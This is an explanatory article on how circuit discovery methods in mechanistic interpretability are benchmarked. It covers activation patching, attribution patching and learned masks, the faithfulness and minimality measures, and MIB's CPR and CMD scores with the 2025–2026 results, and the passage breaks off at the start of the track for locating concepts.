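# Benchmarks for evaluating circuit discovery and interpretability methods

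## What is a circuit, and what must a test of circuit discovery decide?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network computes by examining its weights and internal activity. Much of their work concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a particular task, such as adding two numbers or completing a sentence with the right name. Circuit discovery is any procedure for selecting such a subset.

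Circuit discovery methods often disagree. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two current methods on the same models and tasks. Of the components that either method included in its circuit for a task, only about 23 per cent appeared in both circuits. A benchmark can compare such methods by applying one scoring rule to all of them on the same networks and tasks.

### A transformer as a graph

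Most of the networks studied are transformers, the architecture behind present-day language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. The layers contain two kinds of components. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, while MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, which are small feed-forward networks) transform the vector at each position separately. Each component takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, so researchers call this vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token that might come next, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

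A model can be drawn as a graph because the outputs of its components add up. The input to a head in layer 9 is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components, so a researcher can change one term without changing the others. Each term counts as a connection, or edge, so edges run from every component to every later one, however many layers lie between them. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. This 2019 OpenAI model, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, has long been the standard model to study in this field. The count is so high partly because each head has three separate inputs (query, key and value), each with its own edges.

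Any subset of the edges is a candidate circuit. That makes 2 to the power of 32,491 candidates in a model that is tiny by current standards, so nobody can try them all.

The researcher also has to choose how finely the graph divides the model. Li and Subramani studied recent models with two to four billion parameters. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 components when they counted attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they counted the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

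### Mary, John and the apple

The right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this task as indirect object identification, or IOI, and *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), used it with this wording. A simple rule solves the task: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

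The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the incorrect one. Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences. The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of their logit difference, so a difference of 3.56 means the network gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend this measure over the probability of the right answer, partly because measuring probability can miss components that work against that answer.

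Wang and colleagues assembled a circuit of 26 attention heads for the task by hand. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Two "negative name movers" instead lower the logit of "Mary". Backup heads copy the name only when the regular name movers are disabled.

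To find out which parts of the network matter, an experimenter needs a second sentence for comparison. This counterfactual input differs from the original in a way the experimenter chooses, and it supplies replacement activations (an activation is a number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input). The choice of counterfactual determines what the experiment can detect. The table below adapts examples from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) to the apple sentence.

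| Names in the counterfactual | What changes | Components that the comparison picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary gave | The answer is now John, who stands in a different place | Those that carry the identity or position of the answer |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | The answer is now John, in the place where Mary stood | Those that carry its identity only |
| Mary and John … Sally gave | No name occurs twice, so neither name is the answer | Those that depend on the repetition |
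| Alice and Bob … Charlie gave | Every name, and the repetition too | Nearly everything the task uses |

None of the comparisons in these four rows will reveal a component that responds the same way to both sentences, such as a head that registers only that the next word is a name.

### Patching and ablation

Activation patching means replacing an activation with its value on another input and observing the output. Zhang and Nanda describe a version with three runs. The experimenter runs the network on the original sentence and stores its activations, then runs it on the counterfactual sentence and records the output. The third run uses the counterfactual sentence again, but with one component's activation replaced by its stored value. If "Mary" again scores highest, that component carries information the answer depends on.

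The same experiment works in reverse, with a counterfactual activation put into a run on the original sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda call the restoring direction denoising and the damaging direction noising, and they stress that the two can give different results. If the output needs both component A and component B, damaging either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, but restoring only one has no effect. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but damaging one has no effect because the other still works. IOI has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

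Ablation is the general word for removing a component's normal contribution. Something has to go in its place, and there are several options.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. It is simple, but 0 is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the activation's usual average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it and preferred mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of sentences. This erases what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set matters. An average over IOI sentences would preserve the fact that some name occurs twice, which is the information the ablation should remove, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

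Counterfactual ablation inserts the activation from the paired input, which has the advantage of being a value the network produces in normal operation. Adding random noise to the input lacks this advantage, and Zhang and Nanda found that noise and name replacement identified different heads in the IOI circuit. Mueller and colleagues also tried "optimal" ablation, which inserts a constant trained to do as little damage as possible.

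These options can lead to opposite conclusions. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested their algorithm on two tiny transformers that implement known programs. It recovered the circuits perfectly when ablated activations were replaced with zeros, but did poorly when they were replaced with counterfactual activations. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite earlier tests in which changing the ablation reversed the ranking of discovery methods. A benchmark therefore needs to specify the ablation to compare methods fairly.

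### From scores to a circuit

Most discovery methods follow a common routine, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) set out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*:

1. Score every edge on each example by how much the output would change if that edge carried its counterfactual activation, and average the scores over the examples.
2. Rank the edges. Researchers often rank by absolute size, so that edges which hold the right answer back count as well.
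3. Keep the edges at the top of the ranking and cut the rest.
4. Ablate everything outside the circuit, run what remains on fresh examples, and measure how much of the behaviour survives.

If too little survives, the researcher allows more edges and tries again. Rai and colleagues give 80 per cent as the usual target. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how four models represent the difference between living and lifeless things, used the same loop with a target of 85 per cent. The averaging in step 1 assumes that the network handles all the examples in the same way, which may not be true.

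Methods differ mainly in how they obtain the scores. The direct method, exhaustive patching, patches each edge in a separate run of the network, which takes 32,491 runs per example for GPT-2 small. CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million edges, according to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024).

Conmy and colleagues turned patching into a search algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it inserts the counterfactual activation and measures how much the network's predictions change, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the divergence grows by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. Later tests run on a network that has already lost edges, so the result can depend on the order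 of the tests. On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's edges, all of which researchers had earlier found by hand. The compute required still grows in proportion to the number of edges.

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, avoids that cost with a little calculus. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of patching an edge as

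estimated change = (counterfactual activation − original activation) × gradient

where the gradient is the slope of the output measure with respect to that activation, taken at its original value. (Activations are vectors, so the multiplication is a dot product.) One backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all edges at once. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore replace thousands of runs.

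EAP's estimates are less accurate because we can't infer much about a curve from its slope at one point. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with true patching effects on a small model that completes Python documentation and found a weak relation (R² = 0.27). EAP still matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did, on average across their three tasks.

The estimate can miss an edge's effect. Suppose the output measure rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the original activation is 2 and the counterfactual one is 0, patching lowers the output measure by 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

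The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. If the activation changes in proportion to the input, five evenly spaced steps give slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Their average is 0.4, which multiplied by the difference of −2 gives −0.8, close to the true value of −1. Hanna and colleagues, who introduced the method, also used five steps. In their tests on subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were useless until they contained 1,000 edges, but EAP-IG's did not have this problem. On IOI, both methods levelled off at about 60 per cent of the network's behaviour when they used the logit difference, whereas circuits from exhaustive patching soon passed 80 per cent.

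All of these except ACDC score each edge as if the others stayed in place. Learned masks avoid this assumption. Bhaskar and colleagues give every edge a mask value between 0 and 1. An edge with value 1 carries its original activation, an edge with value 0 carries the counterfactual one, and values in between blend the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the values together, penalizing predictions that differ from the full network's and pushing most values toward 0. After training, each value is set to 0 or 1. On a varied set of IOI sentences, the resulting circuit had 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's, at equal faithfulness. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), masks on components rather than edges also found much smaller circuits than gradient scores did at every level of task performance. However, each new task requires its own training run.

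### The faithfulness ratio

Step 4 of the routine needs a number. Faithfulness measures how much of the full network's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference, correct minus incorrect. N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every edge carries its counterfactual activation.

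Suppose the full network has a logit difference of 4, the fully ablated network has −1, and the circuit has 3. Then f = (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4/5 = 0.8. The circuit recovers four of the five units of logit difference that full ablation removes.

The score can be above 1 or below 0. A circuit that omits the negative name movers may favour "Mary" more strongly than the full network does. With a logit difference of 4.5, it would score 1.1, which indicates missing components rather than a better circuit. A circuit that does worse than the empty circuit scores below 0.

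The baseline m(∅), and therefore the faithfulness score, depends on the counterfactual, so a score reported without its counterfactual is hard to interpret. If the second "John" becomes "Sally", neither name has the advantage and m(∅) is near 0. A circuit output of 3 then gives f = 0.75. If the second "John" becomes "Mary" instead, a network that treated the names alike would have m(∅) = −4, and the same output of 3 would give f = 7/8, or about 0.88. In practice, the circuit's output would change as well.

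The score also depends on how one averages. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* computes the ratio for each pair of inputs and averages the ratios, while Hanna and colleagues average the performance first and then take a single ratio. Suppose the circuit recovers 4 units out of 5 on one pair and 0.1 out of 0.5 on another. The average of the ratios is 0.5, and the ratio of the totals is about 0.75. Pairs whose two inputs the network barely distinguishes count much more in the average of the ratios than in the ratio of the totals.

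Some researchers don't use the logit difference. Bhaskar and colleagues, for example, report the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the network's, which covers the whole vocabulary rather than just two names. This is a stricter test, but it also penalizes the circuit for errors unrelated to Mary and John.

### Minimality

The full network is perfectly faithful to itself (f = 1) but explains nothing, so a test must also account for circuit size. Minimality requires that a circuit contain nothing superfluous, and definitions of it vary in strictness.

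Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network to distinguish four of them. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. Component v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ each output x₁, v₄ and v₅ each output 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and v₆ always outputs 0. The network outputs the exclusive-or of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x₂.

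- A quasi-minimal circuit contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. The set v₁ to v₅ qualifies, because the output fails without v₁.
- In a locally minimal circuit, the removal of any single component breaks it. The set v₁, v₂, v₃ qualifies, although one could remove v₂ and v₃ together without harm.
- In a subset-minimal circuit, no removal of any kind leaves a working circuit. The pair v₂, v₄ qualifies.
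- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest of all that work. Here it is v₁ alone.

The pair v₂, v₄ has no unnecessary components, but it computes x₂ differently from v₁, so strong minimality does not identify a unique mechanism.

Ordinary algorithms guarantee little about minimality. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass of greedy removal is guaranteed only to encounter a quasi-minimal circuit along the way. Repeating passes until no single removal succeeds produces a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the network's size. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers often don't claim to have found the smallest circuit.

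Redundancy also complicates testing, because removing one of two interchangeable heads changes nothing, so a naive test would call each of them superfluous. Wang and colleagues therefore checked, for each head v in their circuit C, whether there is some set K of other heads such that v matters once K is removed. Their minimality score is |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|, where F is the average logit difference. Every head in their circuit changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the network's original logit difference. They also tested completeness, meaning whether the circuit and the full network still behave alike after the same components are removed from both. A circuit that lacks the backup heads fails this test, because removing the heads they back up harms the circuit more than the network. Their circuit did less well on completeness, and a search for the most damaging sets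 of heads to remove found gaps between the circuit and the network of up to 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

### The choices every benchmark makes

With these parts in hand, anyone who builds a benchmark still has five decisions to take.

Contestants may submit a single circuit, a score for every edge, a runnable program or a written explanation. A single circuit's result depends both on how well the method ranked the edges and on whether it happened to choose a good size. Mueller and colleagues therefore judge a method by its circuits at many sizes.

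A test must also decide what counts as a correct circuit. It can check whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, as the faithfulness ratio does, or whether it agrees with a reference circuit. The reference may come from earlier human analysis or from a network built or trained to contain a known circuit. Conmy and colleagues graded ACDC against circuits found by hand. Syed and colleagues did the same with EAP but acknowledged that such circuits are imperfect. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits could share most of their components with a hand-found circuit and still be unfaithful.

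Hidden test data guard against methods that overfit to the test examples. Bhaskar and colleagues observed in 2024 that earlier work had evaluated circuits on the same examples used to find them, and they split their data into separate sets. The private IOI test set in MIB contains names and objects that never occur in the public examples. But new examples do not conceal a circuit that has already been published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints a response in which GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, describes the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, down to the numbers of individual heads, and attributes them to published work.

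A test must decide how to measure the computation each method uses, and perhaps set a limit on it. EAP takes three passes through the network where exhaustive patching takes tens of thousands, and a ranking by faithfulness alone does not reflect this difference. Even when a test sets no formal limit, a method's slowness can distort its results. Mueller and colleagues ran exhaustive patching on fewer examples than other methods because it was so slow, and they suggest this as one reason it did not always come first.

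Finally, a test must decide whether a method may use what it learned beforehand. EAP, ACDC and learned masks start afresh on each task. *MechRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train one program to remove edges from GPT-2 small on twelve behaviours. The program then finds a circuit for a behaviour outside that set without further training. Such a program is an offline-trained predictor, which does most of its computation before the test starts. In per-instance reasoning, a person, a search procedure or an AI agent analyses each network or task anew, as Wang and colleagues did by hand for IOI. A language model working as such an agent combines the two approaches, because it runs new experiments and also uses whatever it learned about GPT-2 small from its training data.

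## How are circuits found in real language models scored?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, compares discovery methods on ordinary language models, whose true circuits nobody knows. Mueller and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. In its circuit track, each method supplies a series of circuits, from very small ones up to half of the network, and two scores summarize how faithful the whole series is. (A separate track covers methods that locate concepts and variables.)

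### Tasks, models and test data

One of the track's four tasks is IOI, the task with Mary, John and the apple. In the arithmetic task, the model adds or subtracts two numbers of up to two digits. The multiple-choice task, MCQA, states the colour of an object, asks for that colour and offers four lettered answers. The prompt contains all the information needed, so the task isolates the skill of choosing the right option. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, puts grade-school science questions in the same four-choice format, with separate scores for an Easy and a Challenge set. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them extensively, and MCQA and ARC because researchers had not.

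The four language models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). A model is paired with a task only if it answers at least 75 per cent of the questions correctly, so GPT-2 small is used only for IOI and Llama-3.1 for every task. There are 12 pairs, counting addition and subtraction as separate tasks. Mueller and colleagues added a fifth network with a known IOI circuit, which has its own score.

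*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes four data splits. Contestants find circuits on a training set, tune their methods on a validation set and check their progress on a public test set. The official scores come from a private test set. IOI has 10,000 training examples and 1,000 in each test set. MCQA has only 110 training examples and 50 in each test set, so a single unusual question accounts for 2 per cent of the average.

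Each example has a fixed counterfactual, and every method is tested on the same pairs. The logit difference compares the right answer with the wrong answer that would be right for the counterfactual. For example, if John gives Mary the apple in the original sentence and Mary gives it to John in the counterfactual, the test compares the logits of "Mary" and "John".

### Two areas under one curve

Each method produces circuits at nine sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the model. In GPT-2 small, these circuits range from 32 to about 16,000 edges. Plotting each circuit's faithfulness f against its size k gives a curve that ends at f = 1 for the full model (k = 1).

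Mueller and colleagues observed that researchers mean two different things by faithfulness. Some want the part of the network responsible for doing the task well. Others want the smallest part that reproduces the network's behaviour, including its failures. MIB has a score for each aim:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve from k = 0 to k = 1, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1 over the same range, and a perfect score is 0.

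Suppose a method's circuits have faithfulness 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 1 at sizes 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The trapezoidal rule approximates the area over each interval as the interval's width times the average faithfulness at its two ends.

| Interval of k | Width | Average f | Added to CPR | Average distance from 1 | Added to CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
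| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.99 | | 0.19 |

The CPR of 0.99 might suggest that the circuits behave almost exactly like the model. In fact the small ones fall short and the large ones overshoot, and the two errors nearly cancel. CMD adds them up instead. (It even overstates them slightly here. Between 0.1 and 0.5 the curve crosses 1, which the rule cannot detect from the end points. Straight lines between the four points would give 0.15.)

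The relation between the scores is simple. Let U be the area by which the curve falls short of 1, and O the area by which it exceeds 1. Then

CPR = 1 − U + O

CMD = U + O

In the example, U is 0.10 and O is 0.09. CPR is above 1 whenever O is larger than U, and it has no upper limit because logit differences are unbounded. Overshoot raises CPR and worsens CMD by the same amount.

Leaving out GPT-2 small's negative name movers, for example, tends to raise CPR but makes the circuit match the network less closely. Arad and colleagues therefore suggest using CPR to find the parts that make a model perform well, and CMD to explain the full algorithm, even where its behaviour is undesirable.

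The evaluation also picks edges differently for each score. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), which used the official evaluation code, CPR takes the edges with the highest signed scores, while CMD takes those with the largest magnitude, regardless of sign. One file of importance scores therefore produces two series of circuits. This explains how EAP-IG can have a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on IOI in Gemma-2. If both scores came from the same circuits, O would be at least 2.20, so CMD would be too.

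### What the size of a circuit means

Some methods select whole components, some select edges, and some select individual dimensions of a component's output. To put them on one scale, Mueller and colleagues use a weighted edge count. Each edge in the circuit counts as the fraction of its source component that the circuit includes:

size = sum, over all edges in the circuit, of (included dimensions of the source ÷ all dimensions of the source)

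k is the circuit's edge count divided by the number of possible edges. If an attention head has 200 outgoing edges, including the whole head counts as 200 edges, including a quarter of its dimensions counts as 50, and including one of its edges counts as 1. Early components have more outgoing edges than late ones, so a method that can only select whole components adds many edges to the count when it includes an early head, even if the task needs only one of that head's connections.

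The nine sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the integrals use a linear one. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that large circuits therefore dominate CPR. Under the trapezoidal rule, the circuit with 50 per cent of the edges has a weight of 0.40 in the total, the one with 20 per cent has 0.20, and the full model, which is always perfectly faithful, has 0.25. The four smallest circuits, with up to 1 per cent of the edges, have a combined weight of 0.014.

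Arora and colleagues note that even a random ordering of the edges gets a CPR of about 0.25, because the curve has to rise to 1 by the end.

The weights create a similar problem for CMD. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 1 per cent of the edges and matched the model perfectly at every larger size would have a CMD of 0.014, which rounds to 0.01, as good as the best published results on IOI. In GPT-2 small, 1 per cent is 324 edges, more than most people could understand as an explanation. A CMD near zero is good evidence that a method ranks edges sensibly overall, but it doesn't show whether the method can find a small circuit.

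### The first comparison of methods

In the original comparison, Mueller and colleagues found that integrated gradients improved on plain attribution patching, that edge-level circuits did better than circuits made of whole components, and that counterfactual activations worked better than other replacements. UGS, a method that learns masks, also did well.

Arad and colleagues later published private-test results for many of the same methods, which show how large these differences are. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, EAP has a CPR of 0.26, about the same as a random ordering, while EAP-IG reaches 1.63. Their CMD scores are 0.15 and 0.02, respectively. On IOI in Llama-3.1, attribution patching has a CPR of 0.26 when applied to whole components and 0.85 when applied to edges. In GPT-2 small, estimating each edge's effect with average activations gives a CMD of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for counterfactual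 activations. This last comparison somewhat favors counterfactual activations, because the test also uses them for ablation.

Each of these patterns has exceptions. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1, whole-component attribution with integrated gradients has a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for its edge-level counterpart. On the ARC Challenge questions, plain EAP has a lower CMD (0.18) than either version of EAP-IG (0.22 and 0.37). Exhaustive patching, which EAP and EAP-IG approximate, scores higher than EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small (a CPR of 2.30 versus 1.85) but lower on both tasks in Qwen-2.5.

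### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks for language, ran a competition based on MIB in 2025. The workshop published its call for entries, *Shared Task*, on 14 May, and results were due on 1 August. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines existing methods in two kinds of ensemble. The parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, one of which interpolates between the two inputs and the other between activations inside the network. The sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores to initialize learned edge masks, so that a fast, rough method provides the starting point for a slower, more precise one. A hybrid averages the three attribution methods with the masks.

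Another team, led by Yaniv Nikankin and including Arad and Belinkov, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how to choose edges from them. As Arad and colleagues describe it, the approach has three parts:

- Bootstrapping recomputes the scores on resamples of the training data. Some edges have a positive score in one sample and a negative score in another, and the method discards them as unstable.
- A ratio rule reserves a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and fills the rest by absolute size. This controls how many edges that work against the right answer enter the circuit.
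- Integer linear programming replaces the usual greedy construction. It treats the inclusion of each edge as a yes-or-no variable and optimizes all of them jointly, under constraints on the circuit.

Nicolò Brunello and colleagues scored entire paths from the input to the output. An edge can belong to many paths, so patching it disturbs all of them. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, alters the messages along one path to remove or replace only that path's contribution.

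The table gives private-test results for each team's best method and for two baselines. Each cell shows CPR (higher is better), then CMD (lower is better). A dash marks a missing result.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.01 | 0.85 / 0.07 | 0.82 / 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 2.08 / 0.01 | 1.16 / 0.08 | 0.98 / 0.22 |
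| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | – / – | 1.19 / 0.04 | – / – |
| Bootstrapping, ratio rule and integer programming | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 2.39 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 | – / – |
| Path scoring | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | – / – | 0.45 / – | – / – |

Mondorf and colleagues concluded that their hybrid had the lowest CMD and the highest CPR. The organizers' final tables support the CPR claim, with the hybrid first or joint first in all three columns where it has a score, but for CMD it is first only on multiple choice. The team also acknowledged that they had simply weighted all the methods equally and didn't know whether the gains would carry over to other benchmarks or architectures.

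The entry from Nikankin's team covered the most models and tasks. Its CMD matched or beat the best baseline's in four of nine columns, but never by more than 0.01, and changes at the smallest circuit sizes alone could produce that margin. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1 it did much worse than plain EAP, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09. Path scoring did well in GPT-2 small but poorly in Qwen-2.5, where its CMD was much closer to that of a random ordering (0.72) than to that of EAP-IG.

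An overall ranking is impossible because many results are missing. The full tables have 11 columns, with addition and subtraction merged into one. The hybrid and the path method each have results in three columns, and the edge-selection entry has results in nine, so 18 of the 33 possible results are missing for each score. None of the three has a result for Llama-3.1 on either ARC set. Arad and colleagues caution that a missing result doesn't necessarily mean a method is slow, since a team may have lacked memory or access to processors before the deadline. They conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric.

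### Methods from 2026

Researchers have since used MIB to test improvements to attribution patching. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) evaluated RelP, which modifies the rules for sending gradients backwards through a transformer. Across five tasks in Llama-3.1, RelP had the lowest CMD on three and the second lowest on the other two. *When Attribution Patching Lies* added a second-order correction, which accounts for how the slope changes between the two activations. The corrected version beat EAP and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of the six task-model pairs that don't involve Llama, all except IOI in Gemma-2. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which traces circuits through the geometry of answer tokens, reported scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG, using only MIB's prompts for IOI and multiple choice.

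A much larger jump came in September 2026, from a method that learns the ranking directly. Arora and colleagues call it Matryoshka Attribution, or MAttr, after the nested Russian dolls. It gives every component or edge a score, all starting at zero, and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a circuit size at random, from one element to all but one.
2. Convert the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to that size, with higher scores getting higher values.
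3. Run the model on an example, blending in counterfactual activations according to the mask values.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the right answer gains on the wrong one.

Earlier mask methods needed a separate training run for each circuit size. MAttr produces one ordering from which a user can extract a circuit of any size. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, training masks for a series of sizes took about 50 times as much compute as MAttr.

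MAttr took first place on the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every pair of task and model, by 46 to 343 per cent. But its training objective closely resembles CPR. MAttr maximizes the logit difference at circuit sizes drawn uniformly from the full range, and CPR is the average logit difference over that range, apart from the normalization. To average 5.6 on MIB's grid, the circuits smaller than the full model would need a weighted average faithfulness of about 7, which means they would favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Such circuits are poor replicas of the model, though the score is a real achievement if the aim is to find helpful parts.

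Arora and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of CPR and propose another measure, compactness. It is how often the circuit still prefers the right answer to the wrong one, averaged over circuit size on a logarithmic scale. This avoids both problems with CPR, because a share of correct answers cannot exceed 1 and circuits between 0.1 and 1 per cent account for a third of the total. However, compactness ignores partial effects. A circuit that nearly closes the gap between two answers scores no higher than one that leaves the gap large.

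*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) examined MAttr's curve on IOI in GPT-2 small and found considerable overshoot. The paper's method, JuntaLearner, addresses the backup heads that hide the importance of the regular name movers. It patches sets of components together and holds some later components at their original values so they can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, patching the regular name movers as a group has an effect of 0.14 on the usual measure, and patching the backups has an effect of 0.74. When later components are held fixed, the order reverses, with effects of 1.16 for the regular name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

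They also introduced two scores that test a circuit by removing it. "Kill" is the task performance lost when the circuit's activations are replaced with counterfactual ones, as a fraction of the loss when those of all candidate components are replaced. "Net" subtracts the average damage that the same removal does to other tasks. If removing a circuit gives a kill score of 0.9 and causes average damage of 0.3 to other tasks, its net score is 0.6, which suggests that some of its parts serve several tasks. On MIB's public test set, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat MAttr's published circuits on kill, net and CMD. MAttr did better on CPR, where overshoot raises its score.

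CMD, like CPR, favors large circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show two curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one that rises early and one that rises late and then overshoots. Both CPR and CMD rate the late one as better, whereas the paper's own summary score, which weights circuit sizes logarithmically as compactness does, favors the early one.

### A common toolkit

In 2026, Seth and colleagues released CircuitKIT, a software library meant for comparing methods on a researcher's own data instead of a fixed set of tasks like MIB's. Methods usually come in separate code repositories with incompatible file formats and different built-in ablations. CircuitKIT puts 13 discovery algorithms behind one interface and stores their results in one format. Seth and colleagues have tested six of the algorithms, including EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC, on several families of models, but have validated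 the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2 small.

Most of these algorithms need counterfactual pairs, which ordinary datasets lack. A user can write templates that build the pairs from spreadsheet columns, or have the library generate the pairs, for example by swapping one person's name for another. The library then checks whether the data are usable, including whether the model answers enough of the questions correctly.

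For evaluation, it offers six diagnostics in place of a single ranking:

- how much behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit carries counterfactual activations
- how much remains when zeros or averages replace those components
- whether the method finds a similar circuit on a different sample of the data
- whether the circuit still works when someone rewords the prompt or adds a distracting sentence
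- whether it beats random circuits of the same size
- whether it transfers to a related task

Only the first diagnostic closely resembles what MIB measures. A method could rank high on MIB and still produce a different circuit from each sample of data, which the stability check would reveal. But the diagnostics don't reduce to one number, so users have to decide which ones matter to them before choosing the best method.

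### What contestants hand in

To enter MIB's circuit track, contestants upload files to Hugging Face and submit the link with a name for their method. For each task-model pair, the files contain either nine circuits, each marking every component and edge as included or excluded, or one list of importance scores, from which the evaluation takes the highest-scoring edges at each circuit size. The system then runs these circuits on the private test set.

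Contestants do not submit the code that found their circuits, so the benchmark does not restrict their methods, and the leaderboard treats all methods alike. The scores could come from EAP's three passes through the network, from long training of masks, from a predictor trained beforehand on other models, or even from a person writing the list by hand.

It doesn't measure running time either. Arad and colleagues note that two methods with similar scores might need very different amounts of computation, and they recommend comparing these amounts directly. Arora and colleagues report how many passes through the network MAttr and competing methods needed, but the submission procedure doesn't require this.

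## How are methods that locate concepts and variables scored?

MIB's second track tests methods that work inside a single activation vector. Such a vector usually carries several pieces of information, so patching all of it changes them all. The methods in this track convert the vector to new coordinates, in the hope that each concept has its own, and then change only the target concept's coordinates.

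### Swapping the carried digit

To add 17 and 25 on paper, one adds 7 and 5, writes down 2 and carries 1. Mueller and colleagues wrote this procedure as a small program and asked whether language models follow it. One of the program's variables is the carry, which is 1 if the units digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise. To test whether certain coordinates represent the carry in a network, an experimenter takes two sums, such as 17 + 25 (the base) and 30 + 47 (the counterfactual), and proceeds as follows:

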